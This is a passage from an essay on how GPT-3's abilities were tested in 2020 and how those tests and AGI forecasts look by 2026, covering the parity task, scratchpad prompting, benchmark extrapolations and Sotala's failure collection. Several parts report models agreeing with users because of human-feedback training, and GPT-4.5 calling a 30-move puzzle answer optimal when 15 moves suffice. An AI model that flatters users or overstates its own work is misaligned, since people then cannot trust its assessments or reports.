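Gwern's rule was similar, but he was less strict in practice. He blamed most failures on one of four causes: a context window that was too short, a poor prompt, noisy sampling, or the way GPT-3 splits text into tokens, which can hide individual letters and digits. Once he had ruled these out, he was willing to consider that language models might be unable to do the task. On this view, a failure is stronger evidence of inability the more prompts people have tried, and stronger still if someone can explain it.

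Successes also need to be compared with chance. If a question has only two possible answers, a user who keeps pressing "redo" will soon get the right one from a model that is guessing. In one LessWrong experiment, GPT-3 played a student who had to decide whether strings of brackets were balanced. A reader counted 18 correct answers out of 32, and guessing at random would do at least that well about 30% of the time.

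As a remedy, a commenter in the replication thread, using the same task as an example, suggested that someone write down an exact prompt and a rule for when to stop, and that several people then run the prompt and compare the accuracy with chance.

In *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a blogger asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and received four confident, contradictory answers. The blogger suspected that OpenAI had people correcting such failures after someone publicised them. If so, repeating the question later and getting a correct answer would reveal little about how GPT-3 handled questions that nobody had complained about.

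### The parity task

The best-documented failure was on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The LessWrong question *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task?* proposed it as a test. It asked for a 1 if the count was even, but in all seven examples a 1 marked an odd count, so anyone who pasted in both would have given GPT-3 contradictory instructions.

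Gwern reported that GPT-3 could not do it. Putting spaces between the digits, so that each became its own token, did not help. GPT-3 usually copied the previous line, and it gave 0 and 1 almost exactly equal probabilities however many examples he added. This is much better evidence of failure than a few wrong answers, because the probabilities would have shown even a slight tendency towards the right answer.

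Parity is hard because every digit matters. Someone who has seen seven digits of an eight-digit string still has only a 50% chance of being right, so a rule that ignores even one digit is no better than guessing. GPT-3 also does a fixed amount of computing for each token it writes. But models of this type add each word they produce to their own input before producing the next (Quanta Magazine, 2024), so GPT-3 can use intermediate results if it writes them down. For 1101, it could write "odd" after the first digit, then "even", "even" and "odd". Each step requires only the previous result and one new digit.

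The answer to the LessWrong question suggested trying this, and people on Twitter did. One invented a notation for working through the string in pairs of digits and reported that GPT-3 "almost" got it right and was "a little mistake prone". In another attempt, GPT-3 was told in simple language how to count the 1s and got through the steps decently, though with some confusion.

These attempts did not overturn the original finding. GPT-3 could not work out parity from examples, but it could almost follow a procedure a person had written for it, an approach the LessWrong answer called "somewhat cheating". Lacker had noticed a similar gap. GPT-3 wrote a correct line of code for reversing a list, but it got the order wrong when he asked it to reverse a list of eight numbers.

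Users kept finding versions of the trick, as AI Dungeon players had with multiplication. Gwern's *‘GPT non-fiction’ directory* credits the user blixt with a 2020 tip to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* reports that splitting problems into parts greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic.

Writing out the steps did not always help. In MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, it brought no benefit at first. The steps went digit by digit, but GPT-3's tokens often contained several digits, so the method may not have suited the way GPT-3 had learned to add.

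Researchers soon took up the idea, as the papers in Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* show. In 2021, Nye and colleagues called the written steps a "scratchpad". In 2022, Wei and colleagues put worked reasoning into few-shot prompts and named the method chain-of-thought prompting, and Kojima and colleagues found that a general instruction to think step by step could be enough, even without examples. By then, researchers were also using parity to study scratchpads. Developers later made such steps part of how they train reasoning models.

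### Larger tests

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, worked with Davis to look for GPT-3's failures. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports their 157 tests from August 2020. Each prompt began an everyday story, and Marcus and Davis judged whether GPT-3's continuation made sense. OpenAI had refused them access, so the researcher Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them. He ran nearly every prompt twice, at temperature 0 and at 0.7.

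They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them in AI Dungeon first, and dropped the ones the game handled well, without recording how many. Some prompts were also near-duplicates. The totals therefore don't measure how often GPT-3 failed at common sense in general. Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 had solved about half of the problems AI Dungeon had failed.

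The individual answers are more useful than the totals. In one story, someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. At temperature 0, GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half, while at 0.7 it sensibly suggested taking the table apart.

Some of the grades are debatable. Marcus and Davis marked a continuation as a failure because a diner borrows a neighbour's spoon in it, saying nobody does this in a restaurant. But readers can dispute the grade because they have the prompt, the setting and the whole answer. Sotala's readers rarely had all of these and saw almost none of the failures.

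Neither collection could show how fast models were improving, because both covered only GPT-3. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Lanrian, 2020) used the scores of all eight models in OpenAI's paper, from the smallest to the full GPT-3, and sorted the tests into 11 groups. To make the groups comparable, Lanrian put each score on a scale from random guessing to the best possible result. For example, on a four-choice test with a maximum of 100%, guessing would score 25%, so a score of 55% would be 40% of the way up the scale.

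Lanrian then plotted these scores against each model's prediction error instead of its size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, which was more than the small ones could use efficiently, so a plot against size would have understated the benefit of larger models. The method relies on prediction error being a good guide to performance on other tasks.

Scores on most groups of tests improved steadily and at similar rates, and GPT-3 did roughly as well as you would expect from the smaller models' results. Arithmetic and word unscrambling were exceptions, with scores that jumped suddenly. The other exception was a test whose questions people had written to fool earlier models, much as Marcus and Davis had filtered theirs. Even the full GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on it. Nostalgebraist had doubted that few-shot results showed a clear trend, and averaging over groups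 of tests made one easier to see.

Lanrian extended the curves and estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times more computing power, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. Without better methods, Lanrian thought it likelier that they would take 100,000 to a million times more, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lanrian estimated that better software and cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years would reduce this cost to perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion.

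Lanrian acknowledged that the forecast was shaky, because eight models were too few to show where the curves would flatten. The scores also depended on OpenAI's prompts. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on one test of word meanings in OpenAI's paper, but according to Gwern, a better prompt raised its score above 70%. Lanrian thought that even near-perfect scores would be little direct evidence that a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas.

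## How the abilities, failures and forecasts look in 2026

Lanrian thought that even near-perfect test scores would be weak evidence that a model could make long-term plans or come up with new science. By the end of 2026, people could judge these abilities more directly, by looking at the work AI had done. AI agents, language models that work through a task on their own by running programs and reading the results, were finishing software projects that would take a person weeks or longer. AI was also helping to resolve mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

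### Apps, algebra and stories

In Sharif Shameem's 2020 demonstrations, GPT-3 turned a sentence into a button counter or a to-do list. The largest projects in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE stands for software engineering) would take people months or years. One was a compiler for the C programming language, which Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, so one mistake in it can break many programs. Some of the projects had no existing solution online for a model to copy.

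METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this kind of progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Redwood Research, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, or grew roughly elevenfold in a year.

A model that succeeds half the time is still far from dependable. METR's tests in February 2026 included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Someone who shared only the successes, as people did with GPT-3 in July 2020, could have posted impressive examples from all 14 tasks.

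The change in mathematics is larger. In 2020, a model in AI Dungeon wrongly answered that x is 4 when 2x + 6 = 10. In late February 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes him calling the solution a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving". Later in the year, according to METR, AI was helping to resolve Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

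Hand-picking matters much less here than it did for GPT-3's poems, because a proof is valid even if it took a thousand attempts. But the proof doesn't show how often Claude fails at similar problems.

The evidence is more mixed for conversation and fiction, which nobody can check the way they can check a proof. Sotala's list included GPT-3 as a therapist and a cohesive space opera from AI Dungeon. By 2025 he was working as a coach and writing stories with Claude. He reported in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) that neither the Claude models he tried nor any version of GPT up to GPT-4o consistently followed an instruction to ask the user only one question at a time.

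In one of his stories, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket, and later in the scene Claude had her touch the object in her pocket. In another, Claude gave characters in their teens or early twenties "decades" or "centuries" of experience, because most people in that world were hundreds of years old. One of these slips came about 5,000 tokens into a conversation, several times more text than AI Dungeon's version of GPT-3 could take in at once.

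### What changed besides size

Developers made models larger than GPT-3, but they also changed how they trained them and what the models could use, so these results are not a clean test of the scaling hypothesis.

One change is that developers now train models on human feedback, by having people compare answers and training the model to give the kind they prefer. Users can now ask for what they want, whereas with GPT-3 they often had to write the opening of a document that would naturally contain it. But people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so this training can also teach models to agree with users. Sotala could get opposite verdicts on a character by calling the character's behaviour realistic or unrealistic in his question. He blamed this partly on human feedback and partly on weak reasoning, since a model that can argue equally well for either answer has only the user's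 wishes as a basis for choosing between them.

Developers then built reasoning models by giving models problems whose answers a computer could check and reinforcing the written reasoning that led to correct answers. This trained the models to routinely work step by step, a technique that AI Dungeon players had discovered in July 2020 when they had characters work through multiplication that way. By April 2025, according to a commenter under Sotala's post, a model might write 30,000 to 70,000 tokens of reasoning.

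Tools helped with the steps that models do badly. GPT-3 had to do arithmetic by predicting digits, but a current model can write a program and run it. An agent building a compiler can try it on test programs, and an agent writing a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, can find out which step fails.

Parameter counts also became a poorer measure of progress. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern predicted that they would stop rising in standard models after PaLM, a Google model from that year, because new research, the Chinchilla scaling laws, implied that the largest models had trained on too little text for their size.

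Sotala thought that by 2025 increasing a model's size alone no longer brought worthwhile gains, because GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, had disappointed people. A commenter replied that this was the wrong comparison, since some of a larger model's abilities may appear only after reasoning training. If that is right, the effects of size and reasoning training can't be neatly separated.

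The 2026 results therefore don't show that a larger text predictor would have been enough. But the scaling hypothesis is only that progress will need no new fundamental ideas, and that has held up better. People were already getting GPT-3 to write out its steps in 2020, and researchers had been using rewards to train programs for decades. Someone who counts combining the two as a new fundamental idea would judge the hypothesis less favorably.

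### Failures that remain

In 2025, the best models still made mistakes on easy questions. A commenter under Sotala's 2025 post recommended PlatinumBench, a set of hundreds of fairly easy problems, and noted that no leading model got all of them right. People had checked the problems by hand, because a mistake in the answer key can make a correct answer look wrong. The commenter thought the number of mistakes a model made on PlatinumBench was a good guide to how well it did real work.

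Another comment describes giving Claude Opus 4 some coaching conversations and asking whether the coach had kept to a maximum of ten sentences per message. Claude repeatedly said that messages had broken the rule because they were under ten sentences long.

In 2026, a LessWrong user reported a subtler problem with asking Claude to assess an article. Models up to Opus 4.6 tended to agree with the user, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 found reasons to disagree over the slightest thing. The newest models did so less often, but the user suspected that they had only learned better rules for when to disagree and still weren't checking the article's claims against a coherent picture of the world. This is one person's impression, and it concerns work that is hard to grade.

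### Sotala's collection of failures

In a reversal of his 2020 list, Sotala's 2025 post collected failures and included a long argument. Its main example is a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a three-by-three board. A piece can move into an empty square beside it, and the task is to turn one arrangement into another in as few moves as possible.

Claude 3.7 offered a solution in which pieces vanished from the board and reappeared. Four other models moved pieces diagonally, which is illegal. One of them, GPT-4.5, called its 30-move answer the shortest and "carefully reasoned and optimized", but an online solver found a 15-move solution.

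A commenter gave a simple proof that 15 moves is the minimum. Each move shifts one piece by one square, and even with nothing in the way, three of the pieces have to travel two squares each and the other three have to travel three each, which adds up to 15.

Claude did much better when Sotala first asked how one might solve such a puzzle in general. It described a suitable algorithm, and when he then gave it the puzzle, it wrote and ran code that found the 15-move solution. Claude could produce a working method but hadn't used it without a hint, much as GPT-3 could write code to reverse a list and then reverse the list incorrectly.

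He also quoted someone who had repeatedly beaten o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, at tic-tac-toe in one conversation with the same strategy, a fork, which threatens to complete two lines at once. In the last game, o1 conceded when it was one move from winning.

Sotala was certain that a little training would fix any of these failures, so he said in advance that future models' success on the same tasks would not change his mind. He was worried that models with so much training still needed more for such simple tasks. He suspected that they were applying familiar patterns without analyzing the problem closely. An AGI would have to cope with situations unlike any in its training, so he thought AGI would require further breakthroughs. He found Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* the most plausible near-term prediction. Ruthenis expected models to keep improving but thought no known approach would be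 enough for AGI.

Sotala had picked these failures by hand, as people had picked GPT-3's successes, so the examples don't show how often the models failed. Commenters also objected that people are bad at applying what they learn to new situations, and that many earlier claims about the limits of language models had soon proved wrong. Sotala replied that one could also count the times people had announced that a new model could finally reason, but it then failed in the same ways as earlier models.

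Sotala had been about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, but the discussion lowered his confidence to "something like 30% at most". A commenter argued that long reasoning gave models a chance to learn to work around such blind spots. While replying, Sotala wrote "let me consider this from an opposite angle", then noticed that developers could train a model to do the same. A model could also check each of its instructions in turn, or look through a story for contradictions.

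Commenters soon reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini-high could find the 15-move answer. At least two of these models wrote a program that tried every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same method but never ran it, and answered 23. Later, GPT-5 still lost at tic-tac-toe in the usual way, while its reasoning version blocked the first fork and won.

None of this counts against Sotala under his own rule. But he also made a testable prediction that models would keep getting better scores in areas such as mathematics and programming, where computers can generate and check many examples, while "failing to produce much in the way of novel results" or to generalise outside those areas.

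The part about novel results was wrong, at least for mathematics. Claude solved Knuth's problem about ten months after the post. Later in 2026, one LessWrong user saw perhaps a decade of progress on the hardest open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, though another doubted that models could yet invent a fundamentally new kind of algorithm. Sotala has since given up an older guess that abstract mathematics would take AI particularly long to master.

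The part about generalising is harder to judge, because proofs are among the easiest things to check. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* (2026) reports that a senior employee at an AI company had pushed back their AGI forecast because gains on easily checked tasks had not carried over to other kinds of work. 80,000 Hours argued that if agents were becoming more autonomous, it was because Anthropic had trained them specifically on such tasks.

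Sotala revisited his post in a comment on 27 April 2026. He thought models were still improving at whatever their developers trained them to do, but still broke down fairly easily when a task was different enough from their training. More training data let them do more everyday tasks but didn't remove that limit. He was therefore unconvinced by predictions of extremely rapid progress within one to three years.

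METR warned later in the year that the faster progress it was measuring might be limited to well-specified tasks. It also said its measurements might understate real progress, since its mathematics scores were not improving much faster even as models solved famous problems. Some LessWrong users doubt that well-specified work differs deeply from other work. They think developers have trained models less on tasks like running a business mainly because such training is expensive. If they are right, more money will close the gap, contrary to Sotala's view.

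### Scoring the forecasts

Most of the timelines from 2020 have not run out.

| Forecaster | Forecast in 2020 | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| phylliidadev | AGI in one to three years | Missed |
| Commenter under Gwern's fiction samples | 50% chance of human-level AGI within 10 years | Open until 2030 |
| *Developmental Stages of GPTs* | "GPT-6 or GPT-7" might be transformative | GPT-6 exists, but its effects are unclear |
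| Perez | 25% chance that scaling and existing techniques suffice; median date 2029 in that case | Open |
| Irpan | 10% by 2035, 50% by 2045 | Open |
| LessWrong forecasting thread | Median of June 2047 | Open |

Even in 2030, the commenter's forecast will be hard to mark right or wrong, because a 50% chance favors neither outcome. A fair score would require many such forecasts from the same person.

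The GPT-6 forecast is hard to check because version numbers no longer indicate the growth in model size that they seemed to in 2020. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Three more hundredfold steps would have given GPT-6 about 175 quadrillion parameters, and no known model is close to that size. It is also early to judge the forecast, which was about an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That took decades, and GPT-6 only appeared in the autumn of 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* points to rapidly growing AI revenue, but also to AI that still struggles to run a business.

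Two years later, Gwern reviewed his own case and wrote that "the curves have not bent" and that scaling was still bringing new abilities. He also recalled a consensus in 2020 that GPT-3 was disappointing. He exaggerated, since the most upvoted reply to nostalgebraist's review expressed disagreement with it.

He also made predictions for the next two years and later annotated them. He was right that video generation would be next to improve dramatically, and he suggested that computer theorem-proving might be close to a sudden advance. He said his most important mistake was expecting the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT, which he describes as a somewhat improved model with a more convenient web interface, became so popular that they rushed to compete. As of 2025, his expectation that scale would make image-recognition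 models hard to fool remained unproven.

In a later comment on *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, nostalgebraist still thought that calling few-shot prompting a kind of learning had caused confusion, and that OpenAI had spent most of the GPT-3 paper matching BERT's results when the model could probably do new things. But he withdrew his claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting of its kind imaginable in 2020, reasoning that the jump in size was so large that the result was worth knowing even if nothing new had appeared. He also admitted he had been too confident that larger models are fundamentally like smaller ones, though he still believed it.

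His 2021 prediction that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal" now looks half right. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, which is not banal, but they differed from earlier models in much more than size, so we can't tell from their success what scaling alone would have done.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks models are already smart enough in one sense, since they can answer questions in quantum physics, but fall short because they get confused, make things up, lack awareness of their situation and are poor at acting on their own. He takes METR's time horizons as a sign that these problems are shrinking. He expects a further delay before AI actually does even half of those jobs,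 and gives a 50% chance that the delay will be less than ten years.

Alexander's median is 13 years earlier than the 2020 LessWrong thread's and 11 years earlier than Irpan's. Irpan's definition may explain part of the 11-year difference, because it required AI to match people at 95% of economically valuable work, including physical jobs.

Changing the definition of AGI can move the date even further. *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, requires novel reasoning, making plans and achieving goals, which is roughly what its writer would have asked of AGI in 2018. By that standard, AGI arrived four years before 2030, the year by which the commenter gave it even odds, but by Alexander's it was still more likely than not to arrive after 2030.
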